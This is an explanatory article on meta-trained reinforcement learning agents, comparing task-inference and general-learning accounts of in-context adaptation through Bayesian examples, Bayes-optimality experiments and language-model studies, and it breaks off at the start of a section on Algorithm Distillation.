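# Task inference or general learning in meta-trained reinforcement learning agents

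## Meta-trained agents and the two accounts of how they adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one neural network on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to each new one. After training, researchers freeze the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The network still improves at a new task as it acts, because each action depends on a record of its recent actions and the rewards that followed. This improvement with frozen weights is called in-context adaptation.

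Researchers agree that meta-trained agents adapt, but disagree about what the network has learned that makes this possible. According to the task inference account, the network identifies which of its training tasks it is facing and then does what earned reward in that task. According to the general learning account, the network has learned a procedure that keeps improving its behaviour with experience, even on tasks quite unlike the training ones. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour on familiar tasks, so most of the useful evidence comes from unfamiliar ones.

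### The RL² training loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step, picks an action according to its policy (a rule that gives each possible action a probability), and receives a numerical reward. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to increase the expected return.

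Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, noted that the best Atari-playing agents of the time needed nearly 40 days' worth of play to master a game, compared with two hours for a human player. They attributed the gap to the lack of a good prior, which forces the agent to rebuild its knowledge of the world from scratch each time. They proposed using a slow learning algorithm to build a fast one inside a network with memory. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, proposed the same thing in the same month. Both groups used a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next.

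A task here is a single decision problem with fixed rules and rewards, such as a row of slot machines with given payout rates or a maze with its target in a fixed place.

1. The training program draws a task at random from a chosen distribution and clears the network's hidden state. It does not tell the network which task it drew.
2. The network acts in that task. At every step it receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It updates its hidden state and outputs probabilities for the next action.
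3. When an episode ends, the environment goes back to a starting state but the hidden state carries over. Several episodes on the same task make up one trial.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights so as to raise the total reward over the whole trial.
5. The program draws further tasks and repeats all this until performance levels off.
6. The researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks. From here on only the hidden state changes.

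Wang and colleagues used one long episode per task where Duan and colleagues used several, which makes no difference to the principle. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that step 4 maximises as

J(θ) = E_M [ E ( Σ_t γ^t r_t ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, the outer average runs over tasks M from the training distribution, and the inner average runs over what happens when the network plays one of them. The sum takes in every reward r_t of the trial, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for a little less.

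The adaptation comes from summing reward over the whole trial. An action that earns little now but reveals something about the task can lead to more reward later, and step 4 rewards the network for taking it. Wang and colleagues tested this with eleven slot machines and five pulls. Nine machines paid 1 and one paid 5, and which machine paid 5 changed from task to task. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount identified the machine that paid 5. Pulling one of the other ten at random earned 1.4 on average, while pulling the eleventh earned only 0.55. The trained agent still pulled the eleventh machine first, then took the 5 on every remaining pull. In their other bandit tests, performance fell to chance when they withheld the reward from the network's input.

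Duan and colleagues tested the method on mazes that the agent saw through a camera view. They trained the agent on a thousand small mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested it on a thousand new ones. Successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agent was making some use of what it had seen of the maze. On mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. The second episode took no more steps than the first in 91.7% of the small mazes and 71.4% of the larger ones.

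### Two readings of the same agent

The agent had never seen the test mazes, so it cannot have memorised their solutions. But it had seen a thousand mazes of the same kind, and it may have learned either what such mazes are like or how to learn. Duan and colleagues gave both accounts in a single paragraph. They wrote that the agent must act "according to its belief over which MDP it is currently in" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a task of this kind), and that training encourages it to learn a fast reinforcement learning algorithm.

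Later writers have distinguished the two accounts. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that the early agents did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. They report a hypothesis that the network finds the training tasks most similar to the current one and acts as if it were in one of those. More recent agents can handle less familiar tasks, which the survey attributes to more advanced learning algorithms running inside the network. Moeini and colleagues list as an open problem why the newer agents acquired such algorithms and the older ones did not.

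Research on newer agents still uses the language of task inference. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes a current type of agent as first extracting information about the task from its history and then using that information to choose an action. This description is compatible with many accounts of how the agent adapts, since any learner must get information about its task from somewhere. To make the disagreement between the two accounts precise, one must specify what the agent treated as possible before it saw any data.

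### One slot machine, two priors

In one example, a single slot machine pays one coin with a fixed probability, called its payout rate, and otherwise pays nothing. Two agents watch four pulls, of which three win and one loses, and each must give the probability that the next pull wins.

Both agents follow Bayes' rule. Each starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every payout rate the machine might have. After each pull the agent multiplies the probability of each rate by the chance that this rate gave to the outcome, and rescales so that the total is one again. The result is the posterior:

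P(rate | data) ∝ P(rate) × P(data | rate)

The agent's prediction is the average of the possible rates, each weighted by its posterior probability.

The broad agent has a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With this prior, the average after s wins in n pulls is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the agent had seen one extra win and one extra loss. Three wins in four pulls give 4/6, or about 0.67.

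The narrow agent trained only on machines that pay at a rate of 0.1 or 0.9, each half of the time, so its prior contains only those two rates. The probability of this run of outcomes is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 if the rate is 0.9, and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 if the rate is 0.1. The odds are therefore 81 to 1 for the higher rate, and the predicted probability of a payout is (81 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/82, or about 0.89.

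Both agents apply Bayes' rule exactly to the same data, so neither has made a mistake, and the gap between 0.67 and 0.89 comes entirely from their priors. In a casino where every machine really does pay out with probability 0.1 or 0.9, the narrow agent's answer is better, and it gets there much sooner. On a 0.9 machine, two straight wins bring it to 0.89. The broad agent needs 80 pulls to reach 0.89 if exactly nine in ten are wins.

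Suppose the machine instead pays out with probability 0.6. After 60 wins in 100 pulls, the broad agent predicts 61/102, just under 0.6, and its prediction approaches the true rate with more data. For the narrow agent, each win multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by nine and each loss divides them by nine, so only the lead of wins over losses matters. A lead of 20 makes the odds about 10¹⁹ to 1, so the agent predicts 0.9 with near certainty, and even unlimited data will not correct it. Its error is now 0.3, up from 0.1 before the first pull, when it predicted 0.5.

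Bayesian updating behaves this way in general when the prior excludes the truth. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that a posterior over a finite list of candidates settles on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data that come from another. When the true rate is 0.6, the divergence is 0.31 for the candidate 0.9 and 0.75 for the candidate 0.1. When the true rate is exactly 0.5, the two tie, and the narrow agent's prediction keeps shifting between them indefinitely. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for much richer sets of candidates. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) work through almost the same case as the slot machine, with a fair coin and an agent whose prior includes only biases of 0.3 and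 0.6. The agent's predictions are close to right after a few tosses and then get worse.

### From Bayes' rule to a trained network

A network need not carry out any of this arithmetic, as Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Suppose researchers draw a machine from the prior, generate a string of wins and losses from it, and train a network to predict each outcome from the previous ones. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. The predictor with the lowest average penalty is exactly the posterior-weighted average described above, so training pushes the network towards that average although nobody computes a posterior. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the trained network as behaving as if it were performing Bayesian inference.

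This is called amortized inference. Most of the computation needed to work out what data imply is done during training. Afterwards, a single pass through the network, which takes little computation, maps the data to an approximate posterior or directly to the best action under that posterior. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) illustrates the difference in energy use with the language model BLOOM, whose training used about as much electricity as 72 Australian households use in a year, while a single reply uses far less than boiling water for a cup of tea.

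Ortega and colleagues argue that the updating happens in the network's memory, which comes to hold the sufficient statistics, the few numbers that summarize everything in the data relevant to the posterior. The narrow agent needs only one number, wins minus losses, while the broad agent needs the win and loss counts separately. The training distribution therefore determines both what the network predicts and what it must store to do so.

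The same reasoning applies to action as well as prediction, and Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how far it holds for real agents. A Bayes-optimal agent has the highest expected return when tasks are drawn from a stated prior, which for a meta-trained agent is the training distribution. de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, derive the RL² objective as a special case of amortized inference that replaces the full posterior over tasks with a single best guess. They also estimated the uncertainty in the trained networks' internal guesses and found that the guesses were overconfident and did not stabilize as data came in. An actual RL² agent therefore only roughly approximates the Bayes-optimal one, and some of its failures will come from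 errors in that approximation.

Ortega and colleagues' guarantee that predictions converge on the truth also holds only if the true task is among the hypotheses. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) adopts the same limit, extending its predictions only to environments within the support of the training distribution (those to which the distribution gives some probability).

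### What separates the accounts

If the broad agent and the narrow agent are both exact Bayesians, we cannot tell which one a network resembles just by showing that it behaves like a Bayesian. We have to determine how far its effective prior extends beyond the tasks it trained on.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) frame the question in the same terms in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In an experiment similar to the slot machine, they filled a fixed number of imaginary urns with balls in random proportions and trained transformers (networks that process a sequence by relating each item to earlier ones) to predict draws from them. They then compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The first had a prior over only the urns in the training set, and the second had a prior over every urn that could have been in it. The transformers matched the first predictor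 when there were few training urns and came to match the second when there were many, even though the training set was still finite. Several other groups have found such a switch, and *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) also describes a task-diversity threshold.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives a reason to think that the two accounts describe different mechanisms, and are not just two names for Bayes' rule with a wide or a narrow prior. The study trained small transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, and then traced which parts of the network produced the predictions. Networks that recognised their training chains pooled information from across the sequence into a representation of the chain, and used it to retrieve stored transition probabilities.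 Networks that had learned the general solution found earlier occurrences of the present state and used what had followed them to predict the next state. The two strategies ran on different circuits, so a researcher could tell them apart by examining the network, without testing it on anything new. However, these were prediction tasks in a two-layer network, and an agent that acts for reward may not have such clearly separate circuits for the two strategies.

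Breadth is also a matter of degree. If a machine pays out on every second pull, the broad agent will keep predicting a payout probability of 0.5, because its prior allows for any payout rate but not for patterns in the order of payouts. A claim that an agent is a general learner should therefore specify the range of tasks.

A wrong estimate can still lead to the right choice, which makes experiments on choices harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of slot machines with linked payout rates, so that if one paid 0.9 the other paid 0.1. These agents then did well on linked pairs with rates anywhere between 0 and 1. This doesn't establish general learning, because the narrow agent would have done well too. In a linked pair, the agent only has to find out which machine pays more than half the time, and it can judge this from how far wins outnumber losses, whatever the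 exact rates are. Training on linked pairs hurt performance when the rates were independent. With machines that pay 0.6 and 0.8, for example, an agent that started on the worse one would see more wins than losses, conclude that the other machine was bad, and stay where it was.

Neither account explains one of their results. Agents trained on linked rates of 0.4 and 0.6 did rather poorly on linked pairs with wider gaps. The ideal policy is the same for both, so the prior cannot explain this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training problem was too hard to solve well, which would make it another failure of copying.

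### What each account predicts

The predictions depend on whether a new task is unseen or out of distribution. An unseen task is a new draw from the training family, while an out-of-distribution task lies outside that family. If the family is all machines with a fixed payout rate, then a machine with a fixed rate of 0.6 is an unseen task for the narrow agent, and one whose rate drifts over time is out of distribution. The table gives the two accounts in pure form.

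| | Task inference | General learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on seen tasks | Fast: a few observations are enough to pick out the task | Slower: the agent must estimate the task from the data |
| Improvement on unseen tasks | Stops once the agent settles on the nearest training task; more data can make it worse | Continues as data accumulate |
| Error after unlimited data | None on seen tasks; a lasting gap on unseen ones (0.3 for the narrow agent at a rate of 0.6) | Shrinks towards zero on both |
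| Behaviour on out-of-distribution tasks | Acts as if in some training task, or erratically | Keeps improving if the task shares enough structure with the training family |

Gibson and colleagues confirm that recognition is faster in their Markov chains, where it needs a shorter sequence to predict well. The evidence for the last row is mixed. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports that, on simple linear problems, transformers learned either a specialised solution that failed outside the training distribution or a generic one that worked across the whole space of tasks, depending on how varied the training tasks were. "Erratically" is in the table because Bayes' rule does not determine what to predict after data to which the prior gives no probability. Müller and colleagues trained a hundred small networks to label the inputs 0 and 1, then tested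 them on values in between, and the answers differed from one network to the next.

Real agents could also fall between the columns, but in the image-labelling experiments of *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), nearly every training run ended clearly on one side or the other. Researchers tend to expect RL² agents to fit the left-hand column, and Beck and colleagues warn that training on a narrow set of tasks may not give a policy that works well beyond them. They contrast RL² with MAML, which learns good starting weights and then keeps changing them by ordinary reinforcement learning on each new task. MAML's designers built in this general learner by hand, and under the right conditions it can learn tasks from outside the training distribution, though only after collecting full episodes of data. An RL² agent has no such guarantee, and any generality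 it has must have come from training.

Which account is right matters for claims that training produces goal-seeking agents. An agent that only recognises its training tasks has goals tied to those tasks, and elsewhere it would repeat behaviour that was rewarded in training, whether or not it still earns reward. An agent with a general learning procedure could find out what earns reward in a new situation and pursue it. Wang and colleagues stress that this procedure may differ in arbitrary ways from the algorithm that trained the agent. The agent would then be a learned optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for behaviour that scores well on some objective.

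## Recurrent agents on bandit problems compared with exact Bayesian agents

For a few simple problems, researchers can work out exactly what a Bayes-optimal agent would do. They can then train a network on the same problems and check whether it makes the same choices and stores the same information. An argument by Ortega and colleagues about the training loss gives reason to expect that it will.

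### Why meta-training favours Bayes-optimal behaviour

A loss measures how badly a network did on one run of data, and training lowers it. The quantity the designer wants to be low is the expected loss over the whole task distribution:

L(π) = Σ_M P(M) Σ_x P(x | M) ℓ(π, x)

Here M is a task, P(M) is the probability of drawing it, x is a complete sequence of outcomes, and ℓ(π, x) is the loss of the network's strategy π on that sequence. There are usually far too many tasks and sequences to add up, so training estimates the sum by averaging the loss over sampled ones. With enough samples the average comes close to L(π), so a strategy that minimises the average should nearly minimise L(π).

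For prediction, ℓ(π, x) is the logarithmic penalty from before, −log π(x), or log loss for short. Write P(x) for the overall probability of a sequence, which is Σ_M P(M) P(x | M). Then

L(π) = − Σ_x P(x) log π(x)

The separate tasks have dropped out, because this loss depends on the outcomes and not on which task produced them. Now compare any strategy π with the strategy of predicting with P itself:

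L(π) − L(P) = Σ_x P(x) log [ P(x) / π(x) ]

The right-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals P. So P is the best possible predictor, and its prediction for the next outcome is

P(next | past) = Σ_M P(M | past) P(next | M, past)

This is the same posterior-weighted average that the two slot-machine agents used.

A network can learn Bayesian predictions because of how its training data are sampled. Tasks that make a given history likely produce more of the training sequences that open with it, so the tasks behind those sequences appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities. For example, the narrow agent's odds of 81 to 1 are the ratio of 0.9 machines to 0.1 machines among its training runs that open with three wins and a loss. A network that fits the average next outcome in those runs therefore learns the Bayesian prediction.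 Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered.

The same argument applies to reward. If the loss is minus the return, the strategy that minimises L has the highest expected return over the task distribution. It is therefore Bayes-optimal, and it explores by the amount that maximises expected return.

Training a network on bandit problems is harder than training it to predict coin flips. Its predictions don't affect the flips, but in a bandit problem it gets data only from the machines it chooses, and early in training it chooses poorly. It has to improve its policy while learning from the data that policy produces. Ortega and colleagues' training method starts with nearly random actions and gradually makes them less random, so that the network can estimate the value of unpromising actions before it stops taking them.

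The result also depends on the loss. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained with log loss to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task approximates Thompson sampling, which draws a task from the posterior and acts optimally for it. Thompson sampling also adapts, but it doesn't always maximize expected return.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* lists two conditions for the argument to hold. Some setting of the weights must represent the optimal strategy, and training must find that setting. The paper also proves that a network without memory generally fails the first condition, however large it is, because the posterior depends on the history.

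Another limit is that training does not constrain what the network does after a history that could never occur in training, because a sequence with P(x) = 0 contributes nothing to the loss L. Ortega and colleagues note that behaviour after such a history depends on how the network happens to generalise, and they specifically mention sequences longer than those in training.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) draws a related distinction between what training should produce with unlimited data and what a finite network actually learns. Results like this one concern the former, while researchers can test the latter directly where they know the true posterior.

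### Fourteen problems with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues picked fourteen such problems. In ten, the network only predicted the next observation. Of those ten, three used coins of unknown bias, three used three-sided dice, two used waiting times with an unknown rate, and two used measurements scattered around an unknown mean. The other four were bandit problems with two slot machines. In two, the machines paid 0 or 1, and in the other two they paid varying amounts around an unknown average. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the program drew new hidden values at the start of each.

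The agents were LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what their memory keeps. Each layer had 32 units for the prediction problems and 256 for the bandits. Training was repeated ten times on every problem and ran for 10 million steps on prediction and 100 million on bandits.

The exact predictors are short formulas. For a coin that is equally likely to have any bias, the predicted probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), and the other nine predictors also need only a few running totals. The optimal choice in a bandit problem is harder to compute, because the best pull depends on what the agent might learn from it and how it could use that later. Computing it directly means following every possible series of pulls and payouts to the end of the episode. Mikulik and colleagues avoided this by using the Gittins index.

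The Gittins index gives each slot machine a score that depends only on that machine's own record, and the policy is to pull the machine with the highest score. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarise the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For a slot machine, the certain option is a fixed payment per pull. The index is the payment at which a player would be indifferent between taking it every time and trying the machine, with the option of going back to the payment if the machine pays poorly.

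Suppose two pulls remain, later rewards count in full, and an untried machine is equally likely to have any payout rate. Taking the fixed payment g on both pulls yields 2g. Trying the machine earns 0.5 on average on the first pull. Half the time it wins, the estimate of its rate rises to 2/3, and the player stays. If it loses, the player takes g. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5g, which equals 2g when g is 5/9, or about 0.56. The untried machine is therefore worth slightly more than one known to pay half the time, because the player can keep playing it after a win and take the fixed payment after a loss. This advantage grows when more pulls remain.

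Scores simpler than the Gittins index can favor the wrong option, as Scully and Terenin show with boxes in place of slot machines. A player already has an open box containing 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two others, keeping only the best prize at the end. Box A holds 14 half the time and otherwise nothing. Box B holds 18 one time in five and otherwise nothing. If the player could open only one, A would be better, since it adds 1 on average against 0.6 for B. But the player can open the second box if the first is empty, so starting with B gives 11.4 on average against 11.3 for starting with A. A box's Gittins index is the size of the prize in hand at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. The index is 12 for A and 13 for B, so it correctly ranks B first.

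Gittins' theorem applies to discounted play that never ends. Mikulik and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step but stopped after 20 steps, when about 36% of the discounted weight of endless play remained (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The Gittins index therefore gives some value to information the agent has no time to use, so it is a very good benchmark for these bandits but not strictly an exact one.

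### Behaviour during and after training

For the prediction problems, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the exact predictor the same observations and summed the divergence between their predictions over each episode. For the bandits, they compared expected rewards, since two optimal agents may pull different machines. They averaged the results over 500 episodes. On all fourteen problems, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact agents, and in the examples they showed, the networks remained so up to step 30, ten steps beyond the length of the training episodes.

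Comparing rewards is a weaker test than comparing predictions. With only two slot machines and 20 pulls, a policy can differ from the optimal one in many situations and still earn almost as much reward. Comparing predictions is more likely to reveal differences because it penalises every error at every step.

Mikulik and colleagues also saved copies of the networks at regular intervals during training, measured how far each copy's behaviour was from that of every other copy and of the exact agent, and drew the distances as a map. The ten runs behaved differently at first and then converged on the exact agent. The networks mastered some parts of the episode before others. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that Bayes-optimal behaviour is a fixed point of the training process, meaning that once training reaches it, it stays there.

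### The simulation test

Agents that behave alike may still use different internal computations. For example, an agent could store every flip and recalculate its prediction from the full record each time. To compare these computations, Mikulik and colleagues used a method from theoretical computer science. It treats both agents as state machines, in which the current state and the new input determine the output and the next state.

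One agent simulates another if there is a map that takes each state of the second agent to a state of the first and meets two conditions:

1. The same input must always take corresponding states to corresponding states.
2. Corresponding states must give the same output for the same input.

If each agent simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

Simulation can hold in one direction and fail in the other. For example, an agent that counts heads and tails can simulate one that stores the whole sequence of flips, because a map can send each stored sequence to its totals. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both map to "two heads, one tail". The reverse fails because the map would have to send the single state "two heads, one tail" to both sequences, and a map can send each state to only one.

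Real networks have continuous states, so the researchers tested for approximate simulation. They ran both agents on identical inputs. In the bandit problems, the trained network chose the pulls, and the researchers fed its choices and payouts to the exact agent. They then reduced the network's state, which had 64 numbers in the prediction problems and 512 in the bandits, to the two to four directions in which it varied most. In the trained networks, these directions captured between 88% and 97% of the variation. A second, smaller network learned the map between the two sets of states from 500 episodes, and the researchers tested it on 500 others. They measured the state error, which is the distance between a mapped state and the state it should match, and the output error, which is how much behaviour changes when the mapped state replaces the original.

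Mapping the network's states into those of the exact agent gave low state and output errors. Mapping in the other direction also gave mostly low state errors, but on some problems the output error was not low. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network behaves partly like the recorder, keeping some unnecessary information about the order of events. The loss doesn't penalise this. Ortega and colleagues had made the same point about their coin-flip network, in which the memory states formed a grid very like the grid of possible head and tail counts.

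On the bandit problems, untrained networks with random weights often had a state error no higher than that of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect. A large random recurrent network tends to reach a different state after each history, so its state effectively records everything that has happened, and a flexible map can recover the counts from it. A low state error by itself is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned to count. The output error matters more because it depends on whether the network has learned to act on what it stores.

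In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues repeated the test on RL² agents and found the same mismatch. On the two-armed bandit, the agents reached near-optimal policies without acquiring the exact Bayesian agent's compact states. They then built agents with a separate module that compresses the history into a few numbers and learns to predict the next observation and reward from them. The policy receives only those numbers. These agents' states matched the exact agent's more closely in both directions of the test.

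Kuo and colleagues also tested agents on machines whose payout rates changed over time, on a choice between two doors with a tiger behind one of them, where the agent can give up some reward to listen first, and on a version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-machine problem. In demanding tasks where the agent had to seek out information, the ordinary RL² agents struggled, and only the agents with the prediction module learned the optimal policy. So training on reward alone can fail to find the policy that is best for the training objective.

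### Counting wins fits both accounts

These results are good evidence that meta-training can produce nearly Bayes-optimal agents on simple problems. They don't show whether the agents use task inference or general learning, because the two are equivalent on these problems.

A network trained on coins whose biases are drawn from a uniform prior behaves as if it were counting heads and tails. This could equally be called task inference, since the counts determine the posterior over the coins it might be facing, or a general learning rule, since the estimate (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) approaches the true rate of any coin. The training distribution already contains every fixed bias, so an experimenter can't use a coin of fixed bias to distinguish the two accounts.

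An exact Bayesian predictor with a lopsided prior can still learn a coin that the prior makes very unlikely, though slowly. One of Mikulik and colleagues' coin problems used a prior equivalent to having already seen one head and five tails, under which only about one coin in 100,000 lands heads more than 90% of the time. After 18 heads in 20 flips, an exact predictor with this prior gives heads a probability of 19/26, or 0.73, on the next flip. After 180 heads in 200 flips, the probability is 181/206, or 0.88.

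*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* gives the general bound for a Bayesian predictor with a prior over a list of tasks. Compared with a predictor that knows the true task from the start, the Bayesian predictor's total extra loss is at most log(1/w), where w is the prior probability of that task. If that probability is one in a thousand, the extra loss is at most about 10 bits, however long the data run. A predictor would lose the same amount by giving a 50% probability to each of ten outcomes that the informed predictor knew for certain. There is no such limit when the prior probability is zero.

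Mikulik and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether a trained network would also learn the one-in-100,000 coin, which would hardly ever have appeared in training. They averaged over 500 episodes from the training distribution, and such a coin would almost certainly not be among them. A network that had learned to count would handle the rare coin, but it would have scored nearly the same as a network that had learned only how ordinary coins from this prior behave and might fail on the rare one.

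### Payout rates that change without warning

A harder training distribution makes the learned procedure easier to distinguish from simple counting. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* trained networks on binary strings in which the probability of a one jumped to a new value at unannounced moments. A good predictor must infer both the current probability and whether it has just changed, since data from before a change are misleading.

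The study timed the jumps by two rules, each of which has an exact Bayesian predictor. Under the first, called partition tree weighting, the sequence has an even chance of a jump at its midpoint. If a jump occurs there, each half has an even chance of a jump at its own midpoint, and so on. Under the second, a jump becomes less likely the longer a stretch without one has lasted. The chance is 1/2 after the first step of a stretch, 1/4 after the second and 1/6 after the third.

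The researchers trained five kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, on sequences of 256 steps, with ten random starts for each. They scored each network by how much its log loss exceeded that of a predictor that always knows the true rate. On the second rule, every network matched the exact predictor almost perfectly from every start. On the midpoint rule, the best run of each kind came close to optimal, except that the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse.

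When the jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as a predictor given the time of each jump. Such a network relies heavily on the timing in its training tasks, which would mislead it on tasks with different timing.

The study then tested the networks on sequences where the jumps came at different times than in training. When the length of each stretch was uniformly random, networks trained on the midpoint rule did slightly better than the exact predictor for that rule. Networks that had copied the exact predictor more closely tended to do worse. This would be expected if the errors came from the prior rather than from imperfect copying, since a network that closely copies a predictor with the wrong prior also reproduces its mistakes.

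The study also ran networks trained on 256 steps for up to 4,096 steps. Every kind of network lost accuracy relative to the exact predictor as the sequences grew, though LSTMs lost the least. The study calls this decline a signature of learned amortized inference. An exact algorithm can in principle run for any number of steps, but a trained network has learned its updates only for the situations that training covered.

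However, part of the decline comes from the test itself. Under the midpoint rule, a jump is most likely halfway through the sequence, which in a 512-step sequence is step 256, where the training sequences ended. The longer sequences therefore also follow a different distribution, and an exact Bayesian agent with the training prior would do worse on them too.

Individual runs suggest that both causes contribute. On one 512-step sequence with no jumps, an LSTM stayed accurate except around steps 128 and 384. In training, jumps were most likely at step 128, and step 384 is where the next such point would fall if that pattern restarted at step 256, so these errors seem to come from the learned prior. A transformer on a sequence of the same length had difficulty from step 256 onwards, at positions that never occurred in its training, which looks more like a failure to extend its procedure to longer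 sequences. An agent may therefore follow a general rule on sequences up to its training length and still fail to follow it on longer ones.

### Departures from Bayesian updating in language models

Large language models also improve at a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Their training data wasn't drawn from a known prior, so researchers can't simply compare them with an exact Bayesian agent. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the prior.

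Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin. It can predict flip 51 straight away, or it can first make up 25 more flips from its own predictions and then predict flip 76. The made-up flips contain no new information about the coin, so for a Bayesian that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant, the prediction for flip 76, averaged over many made-up continuations, must equal the prediction for flip 51. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

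Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Most models passed with 25 made-up coin flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common with 100. When the data were numbers scattered around a mean, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

That conclusion holds only for Bayesians who assume that the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian who thinks the coin might be swapped partway through would fail the same test, and training on ordinary text would reasonably lead a model to predict as if its source might change.

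Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They showed language models 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary counting did not fully explain the models' predictions. Counting that gave older flips less weight fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. The models also started with a bias towards heads, and Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to this bias rather than to faulty updating. Giving older data less weight is a sensible approximation to Bayes' rule when a source's rate may change, as the networks trained on jumping rates had to learn. An agent that seems to depart from Bayesian updating may therefore be following it from a prior that the experimenters didn't have in mind.

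Other errors are harder to explain this way. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open 2024 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families coin flips one at a time and compared their predictions with the exact answer, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The smaller models often stayed too close to one half. The larger ones distinguished the coins better but often overshot, moving towards 0 or 1 when the exact answer was still moderate. Forgetting old flips would make predictions jumpier, but it wouldn't consistently push them past the observed frequency. A prior with little weight on moderate rates could, much as the narrow agent's prediction goes to 0.9 on a machine that pays at a rate of 0.6. The next-flip predictions alone don't show whether these models have such a prior or update badly.

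Two very different posteriors can give the same next prediction. An agent certain that a coin is fair and an agent that knows nothing about the coin both predict heads with probability 0.5, but after ten heads in a row only the second will have changed its prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) addresses this problem with small transformers trained on known priors.

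The method has the network generate long sequences of coin flips from its own predictions. The share of heads in each sequence serves as a sample from the network's prior over the coin's bias if it starts with no observed flips, or from its posterior if it starts with some. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed bias, the recovered prior was close to uniform, and the recovered posterior after 5 heads in 32 flips closely matched the exact one.

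This measures how widely the network's effective prior spreads over possible tasks, which Mikulik and colleagues' comparison left open. It is valid only if the network's output doesn't depend on the order of its data, at least in the long run, and Aswadi and colleagues could not establish that for their trained networks. On linear regression problems outside the training set, the recovered posterior matched neither that of a Bayesian agent with a prior over only the training tasks nor that of one with a prior over every task in the family. They can't yet tell whether the network was following some other rule or the method had stopped working.

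## Algorithm Distillation in the Dark Room and the dispute over what it learned

RL² training rewards only the result, so the network must develop its own way of adapting. In Algorithm Distillation, researchers instead record ordinary reinforcement learning agents as they learn, then train a transformer to predict what those agents did next. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* and concluded that the transformer had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. Some readers took this as evidence of a learned optimizer. Others thought the tasks were so simple that a one-line rule would have performed as well.

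### Copying agents while they learn

The method has four steps.

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source, from scratch on each of many training tasks. It learns in the usual way, by changing its weights.
2. Save the observations, actions and rewards of each run in order, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones. Such a recording is a learning history.
3. Train one transformer on stretches of these histories to predict each action from what came before it in the stretch, using log loss.
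4. Freeze the transformer's weights and let it act on a test task, starting with an empty record. Its own actions and rewards fill the record, and once the record is full the oldest steps drop out.

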